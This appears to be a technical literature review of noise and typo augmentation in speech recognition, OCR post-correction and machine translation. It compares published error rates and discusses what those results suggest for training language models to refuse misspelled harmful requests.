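*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Robust Speech Recognition via Variational Autoencoder-Based Data Augmentation* (Hsu, Zhang and Glass, 2017) separates the effect of clean speech from the effect of having more data. Hsu and colleagues had transcripts for clean recordings of people reading the news, but not for recordings made on buses, in cafés and on streets. To make noisy speech with known transcripts, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses sound into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. The average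 of these numbers over an utterance mostly reflects the speaker and the background, because those stay the same while the words change. They subtracted a clean utterance's average from its numbers, added the average from a noisy utterance, and turned the result back into sound features.

| Training data | Clean WER, % | Noisy WER, % |
|---|---|---|
| Clean originals | 19.04 | 87.80 |
| One noisy version of each original | 26.31 | 57.66 |
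| Two noisy versions of each original | 25.26 | 55.59 |
| Originals plus one noisy version | 19.88 | 55.72 |

Between the last two training sets, replacing a second noisy version with the originals regained 5.4 points on clean speech and lost 0.13 on noisy speech. The two sets are the same size, so this is good evidence that the clean examples themselves protect accuracy on clean speech. It is weaker evidence about held-out noise, because the test recordings came from the same four kinds of place as the training noise. A recogniser that gets more than half the words wrong is also of little practical use.

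The strength of the alteration matters as well as its frequency. On another dataset, Hsu and colleagues added random changes of increasing size to the numbers that encode speaker and background. As they raised the scale of the changes from 0.5 to 2, the error rate on noisy speech fell from 27.7% to 14.3%, but at a scale of 4 it rose to 17.2%. The error rate on clean speech was 3.4% without augmentation, and it rose from 4.1% to 6.4% as the scale went from 0.5 to 4. They explain that large changes can alter the words themselves, so the transcript no longer matches the audio. Heavy misspelling can cause the same kind of label noise.

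Including some clean speech in the training data seems to matter more than the exact proportion. Patel and colleagues varied the proportion between 20% and 70% when training SeamlessM4T, Meta's speech translation model. The error rate on noisy speech stayed between 45.7% and 46.9%, and repeated runs of a single setting differed by more than that.

Baranger and Maison's result seems to contradict this. They mixed noise into every training example, yet their best model's error rate on clean commands fell from 2.7% to 2.1%. But their SNR ranged from −5 to 25 decibels, and at 25 decibels the speech has about 18 times the amplitude of the noise. Many of their "noisy" examples were therefore almost clean, whereas Balam and colleagues' p = 1 run added room acoustics to every utterance. A model probably needs clean-sounding speech in its training data, whether or not that speech has been augmented.

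### Where the gains stop

Liang, Huang and Lipton (2018), in *Learning Noise-Invariant Representations for Robust Speech Recognition*, tested how far the benefits of adding noise extend to other kinds of damage to the audio. They trained a recogniser on 960 hours of audiobooks, pairing each utterance with a copy that had a MUSAN clip mixed in. They report character error rates, which count wrong letters instead of wrong words.

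| Test condition | No augmentation, % | With augmentation, % | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.5 | 6.4 | 2% |
| MUSAN noise at 6 dB | 27.8 | 10.8 | 61% |
| A second speaker at 6 dB | 91.5 | 32.0 | 65% |
| A second speaker at 12 dB | 77.8 | 15.2 | 80% |
| Telephone-quality audio | 14.2 | 12.2 | 14% |
| Reverberation | 24.1 | 21.0 | 13% |

The biggest improvement was for a second speaker talking over the first. Liang and colleagues count this as out-of-domain noise because the voices came from a different dataset, but MUSAN includes speech in twelve languages, so the model had already been trained to ignore other voices. Training with added sounds helped only a little with reverberation and telephone audio, which change the voice itself instead of laying another sound over it. Balam and colleagues trained on reverberation and cut errors on distant speech by 29% to 40%, so models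 can learn to handle it when the training data includes it.

Training on the same kind of damage used in the test does not guarantee an improvement. Balam and colleagues included Ogg Vorbis, a codec for compressed audio, in their training. At its lowest quality setting, the error rate fell from 4.96% to 4.56% on the easier audiobook set but rose from 11.99% to 13.73% on the harder one. The gap in error rate between compressed and uncompressed speech on the harder set nearly doubled, from 1.9 points to 3.6. The paper does not explain why. Averaged over the two sets, errors still rose, but averaged over all the codec tests, which also included two sets of phone calls, they fell.

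Training on artificial noise can sometimes protect against sounds that it does not resemble. Oglic and colleagues used no recorded noise, partly because a network can memorise a small bank of noise clips. Instead, they combined random hiss with filters that remove parts of the frequency range and with simulated room echoes. Their test set had street, car, train, airport, restaurant and babble noise, some of it recorded through unfamiliar microphones. The average word error rate fell from 26.98% to 10.26%. A model trained on the same noise types and microphones as the test reached 7.80%, so the artificial mixture achieved 87% of the improvement gained by matching the test conditions. On clean speech through the familiar microphone, the error rate rose by nearly a third, from 1.96% to 2.54%.

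Removing one augmentation at a time showed that each had a specific effect. Removing the filter that keeps only a wide middle band of frequencies raised the error rate on clean speech through unfamiliar microphones from 7.79% to 12.29%. Removing noise in limited frequency bands raised the error rate in babble from 6.58% to 9.86%, but lowered it in car noise through unfamiliar microphones from 10.46% to 7.85%. Adding plain hiss to the other augmentations made the average slightly worse. An augmentation that helps with one kind of noise can evidently hurt with another, even when the overall average improves.

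Baranger and Maison's work on spoken commands is the clearest case of noise training that reduced errors in noise but unexpectedly raised them elsewhere. The noisy training data contained vehicle sounds, explosions and gunshots. At 5 decibels, training on this data cut the best model's error rate from 13.2% to 4.8% on the same noises, from 15.0% to 5.5% on new recordings of similar noises, and from 12.5% to 6.1% on MUSAN. But its error rate rose from 2.8% to 5.4% on recordings with no added noise from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' speech with different speakers and equipment.

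The average score over all 40 models also fell on Common Voice, possibly because they were trained on only 25 hours of speech. When Baranger and Maison kept the noisy training data but used features from HuBERT, a larger model already trained on a great deal of unlabelled speech, the error rate on Common Voice dropped to 2.0%, while errors on the noisy tests rose slightly. A large language model also starts with broad training, so it may be less prone to this kind of damage than a small network, but we can't infer that from spoken commands alone.

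The kind of noise used in training mattered too. Training on explosions and gunshots alone scored 0.12 on familiar noise but −0.008 on MUSAN, so combined accuracy on clean and noisy speech did not improve there. Training on vehicle sounds scored 0.05 on MUSAN. Tests that used only the trained noises would have suggested that both worked well.

### Does simulated noise prepare a model for real noise?

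Speech researchers can record people talking in a real café or add a recording of café noise to clean speech. The second method misses some effects, such as people raising their voices to be heard. Amodei and colleagues tested Deep Speech 2 on both kinds of recording, using the same types of places for each. It got 21.8% of words wrong in real noise and 45.1% in simulated noise, while human transcribers got 11.8% and 31.3% wrong. Compared with its predecessor, Deep Speech 2 made 68% fewer errors in real noise but only 44% fewer in simulated noise, so the simulated test understated how much the system had improved for people in noisy places.

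For training, the evidence on simulated noise is more encouraging, at least when the simulation starts from real recordings. Patel and colleagues trained SeamlessM4T and OpenAI's Whisper to translate English speech into Hindi, using 50 hours of speech for each. They compared training on clean speech with training on speech that had one of four kinds of noise added: Gaussian noise (an even hiss), pink noise (which has more energy at low frequencies), real recordings from 12 places, and output from a simulator. The simulator copies the frequency profile of a real place, then adds slow changes in loudness, sudden bangs and murmuring voices.

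When trained on clean speech alone, Whisper had a word error rate of 57.2% and SeamlessM4T had one of 43.2%. Adding real noise to the training data lowered these rates to 55.6% and 42.9%, and adding simulated noise lowered them to 55.5% and 42.2%. Gaussian noise raised them to 62.7% and 44.7%. Pink noise made almost no difference.

These error rates look high because the task is translation, where a good answer can use different words from the reference. A more serious weakness is that Patel and colleagues do not say whether these results come from clean or noisy test speech, or whether the test noise came from recordings outside the training set. The results show that simulated noise can replace real noise in training, but they provide little evidence about performance on held-out noise.

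The same paper also tested which effects a simulation needs. For SeamlessM4T, copying only the frequency profile gave a WER of 46.5% on noisy speech, compared with 44.6% for the full simulator. Adding background voices reduced errors on both noisy and clean speech. Adding room echoes increased errors on both, from 45.9% to 48.0% on noisy speech, which Patel and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the echoes in training and in the test. Realistic effects therefore help only if they occur in the recordings the model will be used on.

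Gaussian noise harmed Patel and colleagues' models, while Oglic and colleagues' mixture of hiss, filters and echoes worked well. The filters probably explain part of the difference, since plain hiss did not help Oglic and colleagues' network either. The models' starting points may also matter. Oglic and colleagues' network learned only from clean speech, so almost any variety was useful, whereas Whisper had already learned from 680,000 hours of varied audio.

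Xie, Pang and colleagues' *Mega-ASR* (2026) has the most detailed comparison of real and simulated test noise. They simulated seven kinds of damage, combined them in 54 plausible ways, and produced 2.4 million clips to train Qwen3-ASR, a recent open speech recogniser. They left out clips with a WER above 70% because these made training unstable. The test set contains both real and simulated recordings.

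| WER, % | Real, before | Real, after | Simulated, before | Simulated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | 7.51 | 6.33 | 9.52 | 8.26 |
| Echo | 10.40 | 8.62 | 14.61 | 12.59 |
| Recording faults | 9.57 | 7.65 | 19.42 | 14.21 |
| Transmission dropouts | 4.16 | 2.59 | 4.19 | 2.62 |
| Several at once | 3.30 | 2.73 | 5.39 | 4.57 |
| Distant speech | 2.23 | 2.35 | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| Electronic distortion | 1.54 | 1.71 | 3.41 | 3.72 |

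Wherever training reduced errors on simulated clips, it also reduced them on real ones, often by a similar proportion. Errors on distant speech and electronic distortion rose slightly in both, so a simulated test would have predicted the direction of every change in the table. The results agree partly because Xie and colleagues repeatedly adjusted each simulated effect until training on it worked well on real recordings. A developer who guesses at noise settings should not expect the same agreement.

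Ordinary noise augmentation accounted for only about 40% of the improvement that Xie and colleagues achieved on VOiCES. Ordinary training on the simulated clips reduced the WER from 8.94% to 8.31%. Their full method, which used a staged training schedule followed by reinforcement learning that rewards better transcripts, reduced it to 7.35%.

*SimClass* (2025) used a video game engine to create a set of simulated classroom speech. It reports that simulated classroom noise improved recognition of real classroom speech significantly more than recordings of adults babbling did, another case where a specific simulation beat a generic one. On one of two test sets, training on the simulated classrooms even worked better than training on a limited amount of real classroom speech.

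### The cost on clean speech in recent models

Noise augmentation can also improve results on ordinary recordings. In *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR*, Rahman (2026) trained a small version of Whisper on 113 hours of Pashto, a language it could not previously transcribe. In one run, Rahman altered the speed of recordings and added Gaussian noise at 15 decibels, with a 70% probability per recording. The WER was 27.13%, compared with 34.38% for an otherwise identical run without augmentation. Rahman tested both models on volunteer recordings without added noise, and suggests that augmentation kept the model from overfitting to a limited set of speakers.

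The 7.25 points should not all be credited to the noise, because it was added together with speed changes, which may account for most of the difference. The settings also mattered, since another run without augmentation, but with a higher learning rate, larger batches and more precise arithmetic, reached 28.63%. Most of the difference may therefore be due to poorly chosen settings in the baseline.

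Recognisers that already work well have less to gain on clean speech and more to lose. Xie and colleagues' training lowered Qwen3-ASR's average WER on three noisy benchmarks from 7.93% to 6.70%. WER on clean audiobooks rose from 1.62% to 1.78% on the easier set and from 3.40% to 3.57% on the harder one. The changes were larger on other standard tests, so a developer who checked only the audiobooks would have missed them. Error rates rose from 3.93% to 5.43% on one Mandarin set and from 6.25% to 7.44% on the English part of VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches, but fell from 7.42% to 5.8% on a different Mandarin set.

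Xie and colleagues avoided most of the damage by keeping both models. A small classifier sends clean recordings to the original recogniser and degraded ones to the noise-trained one. This brought the WER back to 6.26% on VoxPopuli and 1.63% on the easier audiobooks, while the average on the noisy benchmarks rose only from 6.70% to 6.76%. However, the improvement on the second Mandarin set disappeared, and the WER there returned to 7.37%.

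If refusal training behaves like speech recognition, developers should keep correctly spelled prompts in the data and expect a large improvement on typos that resemble the added ones. The loss on clean prompts should usually be small, though it could be a point or more on some kinds of request. Training on keyboard slips may help as little with errors that work differently, such as phonetic spellings, as training on background noise helped with reverberation. Speech recognition has no equivalent of over-refusal, but Baranger and Maison's models did worse on new speakers while improving on every noisy test. A developer who tests only misspelled harmful prompts could miss a similar loss.

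## What did OCR research learn about matching artificial noise to real errors?

Some OCR researchers add artificial noise to page images to train the recogniser. Others add it to text to train a program that processes the recogniser's output, such as one that finds names in old newspapers. Text noise is closer to a misspelled prompt, because the program receives wrong characters without the original page, just as a chatbot receives typos without the text the user meant to type.

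### Damaging page images

Paper documents pick up damage in stages, and *Augraphy* (Groleau, Chee and colleagues, 2022) presents a software library that copies these stages. It first alters the ink, for example by adding the streaks left by a printer running out of ink. It then generates a paper texture, prints the ink onto it, and applies effects such as folds, fax noise or marks from a dirty photocopier. Each of the 26 effects has its own probability of being applied, so one clean page can yield many different damaged ones.

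Not all of this realism helps. Pipatanakul (2026), in *How Far Can Synthetic Data Take Thai OCR?*, varied the features of synthetic training pages and tested the resulting models on real Thai documents. Removing backgrounds, pictures and scanner marks had no consistent effect. Restricting the text to a single typeface, which reduced the variety of letter shapes, did more harm. It raised the median character error rate on handwriting from 43.2% to 49.9% for a model that reads whole pages, and from 50.8% to 62.1% for one that reads cropped regions.

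Pipatanakul also replaced the text on real Thai pages with the same words in computer fonts. A whole-page model trained on these reconstructions had a median error rate of 1.82% on printed pages, close to the 1.31% of a model trained on the originals. The mean error rate, which a few very bad pages can raise sharply, was 16.20% against 9.79%. Synthetic training worked nearly as well on a typical page but left more severe failures. For the model that reads cropped regions, training on the reconstructed Thai pages worked much worse than training on pages based on English documents (15.59% error against 5.52%), and Pipatanakul found no explanation.

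*What Is Wrong with Synthetic Data for Scene Text Recognition?* (2026) deals with text in photographs, such as shop signs. A model pre-trained on synthetic images and then fine-tuned on 32,000 real ones did as well as a model trained on all 3.2 million real images.

Synthetic images can be more misleading in tests than in training. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (Singh, 2026) compared ten recognisers on the script used for Hindi, scoring how well short runs of characters and words matched the correct text. All ten scored between 91 and 98 out of 100 on clean computer-rendered sentences, but between 10 and 86 on real scans. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tied at 96.5 on the rendered text, but scored 58.5 and 86.3 on the scans. The scans contained single words and short phrases from old Sanskrit books, so the drop is not purely an effect of scanning. Even so, scores on the rendered text did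 not predict which systems would do well on the scans.

### Turning a recogniser's mistakes into noise

To corrupt text realistically, researchers often use a character confusion matrix, a table of how often a recogniser turns each character into each other one. Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020), in *NAT*, describe the procedure:

1. Align the OCR output with the correct text, using the smallest number of replacements, insertions and deletions that turns one into the other.
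2. Count what happened to each correct character.
3. Divide by the number of times the character occurred, which gives probabilities.
4. To corrupt new text, draw a replacement for each character from its row of the table.

An inserted character has no original, so the program places an empty symbol, ε, before the word and after every letter. Usually ε stays empty, but occasionally the program draws a character for it, which inserts that character into the word. A letter can also turn into ε, which deletes it.

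Suppose that an aligned collection gives these counts for three characters:

| Correct character (invented counts) | Occurrences | Read correctly | Misread | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1,000 | 960 | 30 as c, 6 as o | 4 |
| l | 500 | 450 | 40 as the digit 1, 10 as i | 0 |
| m | 200 | 180 | 16 as n | 4 |

Suppose also that ε becomes a character one time in 500. To corrupt "elm", the program expands it to ε e ε l ε m ε and draws an output for each of the seven symbols. The word stays unchanged with probability 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.998⁴, or about 77%. It becomes "e1m", with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, with probability 0.96 × 0.08 × 0.90 × 0.998⁴, or about 6.9%.

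Uniform noise makes all replacements equally likely. If it also changed "l" 10% of the time but chose evenly among the 61 other letters and digits, "elm" would become "e1m" in about one copy in 700 instead of one in 15. It would become "eqm" just as often, though a recogniser would hardly ever make that mistake. A model given uniform noise is therefore trained mostly on errors it will rarely encounter.

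### Noise-Aware Training

Namysl and colleagues tested whether this matters for finding names of people, places and organisations in text. This task resembles refusal training in one useful way, since the correct label stays the same when somebody misspells the input. They trained models with uniform noise and compared two objectives. Write L₀(x, y) for the ordinary loss, with c(x) again standing for a corrupted copy of x. The data augmentation objective adds the loss on the corrupted copy:

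L₀(x, y) + α · L₀(c(x), y)

The stability objective instead penalises any difference between the model's predictions for the two copies:

L₀(x, y) + α · D( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | c(x)) )

The weight α sets how much the extra term counts, and was 1 in the main experiment. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for each word sums P(j) · log(P(j)/Q(j)) over the possible labels j, where P is the clean prediction and Q the noisy one. It is zero when the predictions agree. If a model gives "Paris" a 90% chance of being a place and a 10% chance of being an organisation, but gives "Pariz" a 50% chance of each, D is about 0.37.

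The stability term trains the model to make the same prediction on the corrupted copy as on the clean one, even when the clean prediction is wrong. It never uses the correct label for the corrupted copy. Some consistency methods for safety training build on the same idea.

The scores below are F1 on English news. One model uses FLAIR, an older kind of word representation, and the other uses BERT, an early transformer.

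| Model and objective | Clean | OCR errors | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR, ordinary | 92.05 | 76.44 | 75.09 |
| FLAIR, augmentation | 92.56 | 84.79 | 83.57 |
| FLAIR, stability | 91.99 | 84.39 | 82.43 |
| BERT, ordinary | 90.91 | 68.23 | 65.65 |
| BERT, augmentation | 90.84 | 79.34 | 75.44 |
| BERT, stability | 90.95 | 78.22 | 73.46 |

Augmentation halved the gap between scores on clean text and scores on text with OCR errors for both models, although neither was trained on OCR errors. Scores on clean text changed little. Across eight combinations of model and dataset in English and German, they changed by between −0.31 and +0.57 points with augmentation, and by between −0.62 and +0.20 points with stability training.

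Namysl and colleagues got at most slightly better results when they trained with noise from the same confusion matrix that produced the test errors. They concluded that developers don't need to know the exact noise in advance. But the test errors were sampled from a confusion matrix for Tesseract, a widely used open-source recogniser, rather than taken from scanned pages. A confusion matrix treats each character separately, so the test may have missed what makes real OCR errors distinctive.

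### Learning the errors, and changing the engine

A year later, the same team (Namysl, Behnke and Köhler, 2021) pointed out in *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling* that real OCR errors are unevenly spread. Many sentences have no errors, and a few are barely legible. Uniform noise and confusion matrices both spread errors much more evenly, so most corrupted sentences are moderately damaged. This could explain why the matrix had shown no clear advantage.

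To get more realistic errors, they rendered 10 million sentences as images in 90 fonts, distorted the images, and ran Tesseract 4 on them. They then trained a neural network to turn the correct text into Tesseract's output, the reverse of a spelling corrector. At each step the network samples a character from its predictions instead of taking the most likely one, so it produces varied errors. One version of the network processes single words and another processes whole sentences.

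This time the test text came from running OCR on distorted images. The table gives F1 scores for finding names after training with the augmentation objective.

| Training noise | Clean | Tesseract 4 | Tesseract 3 | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.54 | 84.71 | 80.48 | 88.79 |
| Uniform | 92.39 | 88.01 | 85.59 | 90.77 |
| Confusion matrix | 92.56 | 88.62 | 85.29 | 90.82 |
| Learned, by word | 92.76 | 89.39 | 85.38 | 90.92 |
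| Learned, by sentence | 92.81 | 88.96 | 84.38 | 90.77 |

On Tesseract 4, the engine that supplied the training errors, the best learned noise beat uniform noise by 1.4 points. On the older Tesseract 3, this advantage disappeared, and the sentence version did 1.2 points worse than uniform noise. When a program inserted human misspellings from published lists, all four kinds of noise gave nearly the same score. Uniform noise gave about 70% of the best improvement on Tesseract 4 and all of it on Tesseract 3.

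Namysl and colleagues also retrained the FLAIR representations on the 10 million sentences of OCR output, which helped on every noisy test. Combined with uniform noise, this raised the scores to 90.12 on Tesseract 4, 87.28 on Tesseract 3 and 91.10 on human misspellings, with 92.45 on clean text. Broad exposure to noisy text before training on the task therefore helped more than realistic noise during it. Large language models have already been trained on a lot of misspelled web text, so realistic noise might add less in refusal training, though nobody has tested this on refusals.

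Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, used real handwriting. They hired more than 20 people to copy out sentences from Chinese schoolchildren's essays and photograph the pages, then ran two commercial recognisers on the photographs. The task was to detect metaphor, personification and parallelism. They simulated OCR errors in three ways:

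- A confusion matrix of whole tokens replaced tokens independently.
- A search found the tokens that most affected the model's answer and swapped them for plausible misreadings.
- A neural network learned from about 40,000 pairs of correct and recognised text, so that it could imitate errors that run across several characters. In one real example, a recogniser turned a sentence about a meditating tortoise into something about a jet-black box.

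Averaging their BERT results over the three tasks, and over both recognisers for the OCR column, gives these F1 scores:

| Training | Clean | Real OCR output |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 81.3 | 76.8 |
| Random edits | 82.3 | 78.5 |
| All three simulations | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| Simulations, stability loss and hard examples | 83.7 | 81.5 |

Realistic noise added 0.9 points over random edits, and changing how the model trained on that noise added another 2.1. The full method uses a stability loss and concentrates each round of training on the sentences whose internal representations change most when corrupted. Both gains are suggestive at best, since each test set contains only 48 to 156 positive examples. For parallelism, missing one more sentence lowers recall by two points.

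### Correcting OCR output

Realistic noise has mattered more in post-correction, where a model rewrites OCR output as correct text. The model has to work out which letter the recogniser misread, so it helps to know that "1" often stands for "l". A refusal model, by contrast, only has to recognise what the request is about.

*Leveraging Text Repetitions and Denoising Autoencoders in OCR Post-correction* (Hakala, Vesanto and colleagues, 2019) estimated a confusion matrix for old Finnish newspapers without manual corrections. Newspapers often reprinted the same passages, so the team aligned groups of at least 20 copies and took the most common character at each position as correct. Without correction, 29.1% of words were wrong. A corrector trained on uniform noise reduced this to 25.4%, and one trained on noise generated from the confusion matrix reduced it to 23.2%. A corrector trained on manually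 corrected pages reached 16.8%, so the realistic noise produced just under half the improvement that real examples did. The team suspects that its one-for-one character replacements missed more complicated errors.

Whether such noise helps with another recogniser depends on what it imitates. In *Advancing Post-OCR Correction*, Guan and Greene (2024) trained ByT5, a language model that reads text byte by byte, on four kinds of noise. They took their training errors from Google's recogniser and tested the model on Tesseract's output.

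| Character error rate, % | English | Icelandic | Russian | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 4.96 | 10.09 | 4.13 | 34.12 |
| Random edits | 4.02 | 9.42 | 3.34 | 30.21 |
| Google's actual output | 3.36 | 9.45 | 3.13 | 28.14 |
| Google's error probabilities, rescaled | 2.96 | 8.39 | 2.34 | 25.98 |
| Replacements by visual similarity | 3.00 | 8.28 | 2.14 | 25.28 |

Training on Google's actual output, the most authentic noise in the table, worked less well than training on an imitation of it. Guan and Greene attribute this to Google's recogniser making fewer mistakes than Tesseract, which meant the corrector was trained mostly on lightly damaged text. The imitation kept the pattern of errors but varied their rate between 0% and 15%. Noise based on visual similarity, which uses no recogniser, did as well or better in most of these languages. Letters that look alike are a problem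 for any recogniser, so this noise captures a cause of errors that different engines share.

In Singh's experiment with Hindi, a corrector trained without that variety made other systems' output worse. Singh trained a ByT5 model on 6,000 pairs of correct text and output from one recogniser, EasyOCR. On clean images, the corrector lowered EasyOCR's character error rate from 2.82% to 2.62%, but it raised the rates of three other systems from 2.35% to 2.98%, from 3.20% to 4.93% and from 3.58% to 5.62%. On blurred images it raised even EasyOCR's rate, from 3.05% to 3.50%, although the training included blur. The test had only 100 sentences per condition, but the pattern is a clear case of shifting a gap.

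Training on uniform noise can also increase errors. The main difficulty in *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov, 2026) is that official Uzbek documents mix Latin and Cyrillic letters that look identical, such as the two versions of "a". With the same ByT5 model and settings, training on random noise increased character errors on real scans by 7.1%, while training on noise that swapped look-alike letters reduced them by 15.1%. Random edits rarely swap look-alike letters, so they give the model almost no practice at fixing these errors.

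The final Uzbek system reduced errors by 36.2%, but it also trained on documents of the same type and rejected any rewrite that changed more than three characters. Its noise proportions came from 359 errors in the test documents themselves, so the figure probably overstates its performance. All the documents came from one organisation. In the same paper, a rule-based corrector restored 99.3% of look-alike letters in artificial noise but only 7.2% in real scans, which shows how a synthetic test can mislead.

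Post-correction can change text that was already right, which is roughly comparable to over-refusal. Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model prompted to correct the Uzbek text, lowered the overall error rate by 7.6% but introduced 1,132 new errors, partly by rewriting codes such as building-standard numbers. The final ByT5 system introduced 84. Guan and Greene's best method lowered the average error rate in Irish but made a quarter of the sentences worse.

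Other studies of language models had mixed results. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes improved transcripts when prompted to correct them, while all the open models it tested made them worse. Those models are now old. Fine-tuning appears more dependable. *Scrambled text* reports that fine-tuning a language model on artificially corrupted text cut character errors by 55% compared with the same model without fine-tuning, and worked better than training on real OCR errors. In the Finnish study, real errors were clearly better, so their advantage probably depends on how many a developer has and how good the artificial noise is.

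### How far random noise can go

Random noise still works for some tasks. Michail, Opitz and colleagues (2025), in *Cheap Character Noise for OCR-Robust Multilingual Embeddings*, randomly altered 5% of the characters in 20,000 sentences and trained search models to treat each altered sentence like its original. Training took about 20 minutes on one graphics card. One model's accuracy at matching translations in digitised Luxembourgish newspapers from 1840 to 1950 rose from 83.8% to 88.0%. The training included no Luxembourgish, no real OCR output and no imitation of OCR errors, so this is good evidence that the benefits of training on random noise transfer to natural noise.

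Only part of the improvement is robustness to OCR errors, because the same training also helped on clean text. On French and German text, it raised accuracy from 79.1% to 83.4% when the candidate translations contained OCR errors from hard-to-read type, and from 90.5% to 93.1% when the text was clean, so the gap narrowed only from 11.4 points to 9.7. Michail and colleagues also trained on a set of news translations with and without noise, which isolates the effect of the noise better. In that comparison, noise added 1.2 points on the Luxembourgish newspapers and 0.6 on the hard-to-read type. However, the training that worked best on the newspapers lowered the score on a separate clean-text test of sentence similarity in other languages from 78.9 to 77.5.

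Matching artificial noise to real errors seems to help when the errors are narrow and systematic, and when the model must correct them exactly. For tasks that only require the gist, random noise often gives most of the benefit and is less likely to make the model depend on one source of errors. Refusal looks more like a task that only requires the gist, except when a typo turns a crucial word into another real word.

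### What a confusion matrix for typing would require

A developer who wanted realistic typos for refusal training would need pairs of what people typed and what they meant to type. OCR researchers can produce millions of such pairs by printing known text and running a recogniser on it, but there is no equivalent method for typing. Volunteers could copy sentences, but they would make mostly typing slips and few spelling mistakes, because they could see the correct spelling. Keystroke logs show corrections, but only of errors the typist noticed. Annotators could correct real prompts, but they would sometimes have to guess the intended word, and a wrong guess about a harmful request could change its label.

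Measuring how often people make each typo takes a lot of data. Suppose a letter makes up 2% of text and people hit a particular neighbouring key instead once in 1,000 times. Collecting ten examples of that typo would take about 500,000 characters, or 5,000 messages of 100 characters each. A phone keyboard with autocorrect produces different errors from a laptop, so each would need its own estimate. Languages differ as well. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2026), which comes with a program for simulating typos in several languages, found that models generally tolerate typos better in languages with plentiful training data.

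The method would also need changes. An alignment that allows only replacements, insertions and deletions records "teh" for "the" as two errors, and a model that draws each letter independently from a confusion matrix would almost never recreate the swap. The noise model would have to include swaps, phonetic spellings of whole words, and the difference in error rates between careful and careless typists. It would also need examples from both harmful and benign prompts, and testing on people whose typing was not used to estimate it.

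Realistic noise added little benefit beyond the OCR engine whose errors it copied, so a modest collection of real typing errors may be more useful for testing than for generating training noise. A developer could train on varied, easily generated noise and set the real errors aside to check whether the improvement holds for actual users.

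## Does training on random typos help with the errors people make?

Machine translation has the most direct tests of this question, and two of its best-known papers give opposite answers. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, found that training on errors made by a program was almost no help with errors made by people. Two years later, Karpukhin and colleagues found that such training could recover up to half of the quality lost to human errors. Both papers measure quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human translator's.

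### Two experiments with opposite results

Belinkov and Bisk translated TED talks from German, French and Czech into English. To get natural noise, they collected pairs of misspelled and corrected words from Wikipedia's edit history and from language learners' writing. They replaced each word with a misspelling wherever they had one, which changed 40% of the words in the German test. Their synthetic noise swapped two letters in a word, scrambled its letters, or replaced one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard. They trained a separate copy of the same network on each kind of noise and on each of several mixtures.

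| German training text | Clean | Swapped letters | Adjacent keys | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Swapped letters | 32.66 | 34.76 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| Adjacent keys | 32.87 | 10.13 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Scrambled words and adjacent keys | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
| Natural errors | 25.79 | 8.20 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Scrambled words, adjacent keys and natural errors | 31.29 | 30.93 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

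Training on adjacent-key typos almost eliminated the damage from those typos but did not change the score on natural errors. The best purely synthetic mixture raised the score on natural errors by only 1.6 points and lowered the score on clean text by 2.8.

Training on natural errors seems to have worked perfectly on natural errors and badly on clean text, but both results depend a lot on how Belinkov and Bisk built the data. Their German list covered just 1,344 words, with two or three misspellings each, and they used it for both training and testing. The network could therefore learn a few thousand misspellings as extra vocabulary, so its score of 34.59 is weak evidence of how it would handle misspellings outside the list. The listed words made up 37% of the training text, and the program replaced them with misspellings every time they occurred, so the network hardly ever saw their correct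 spellings. This is the same mistake as training a speech recogniser without any clean speech, and it probably explains much of the nine-point loss on clean text.

Karpukhin and colleagues used the same translation benchmark and error lists from the same kinds of sources, but used the natural errors only for testing. For training, they added noise using the mixture of four edits described earlier, which left 60% of words clean. They also varied how many words in the test contained an error.

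| Source language | Misspelled words in test, % | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, noisy training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0 | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 |
| German | 2.4 | 32.73 | 32.95 | +0.22 |
| German | 9.7 | 27.93 | 31.32 | +3.39 |
| German | 39.4 | 12.49 | 23.34 | +10.85 |
| French | 0 | 39.61 | 39.94 | +0.33 |
| French | 3.3 | 37.34 | 38.49 | +1.15 |
| French | 13.5 | 30.48 | 34.07 | +3.59 |
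| French | 53.7 | 11.48 | 19.43 | +7.95 |
| Czech | 0 | 27.48 | 27.09 | −0.39 |
| Czech | 1.6 | 26.63 | 26.51 | −0.12 |
| Czech | 6.1 | 24.31 | 24.91 | +0.60 |
| Czech | 24.5 | 16.64 | 18.91 | +2.27 |

When the German test text contained as many human errors as the list allowed, noisy training cut the gap between clean and misspelled text from 21.7 points to 10.2. The training contained no human errors, so the benefit transferred to errors it had not covered. The effect was weaker in the other languages, with the same training recovering 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech.

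The headline figure comes from text in which two words in five are misspelled, far more than in most people's typing. If we interpolate linearly between the measured points, noisy training starts to help in German when about 1.8% of words are misspelled, and in Czech at about 2.3%. These thresholds are rough because differences of a few tenths of a BLEU point may be chance. Still, someone who misspells one word in 50 would hardly notice the benefit.

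### Why the results differ

Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of edits, because Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise never added or removed a letter. To check this, they trained on each edit alone and on all but one, then tested on the most heavily misspelled German text. Training with all four edits raised the score from 12.49 without noise to 23.34.

| Edit | BLEU with only this edit | BLEU with the other three |
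|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

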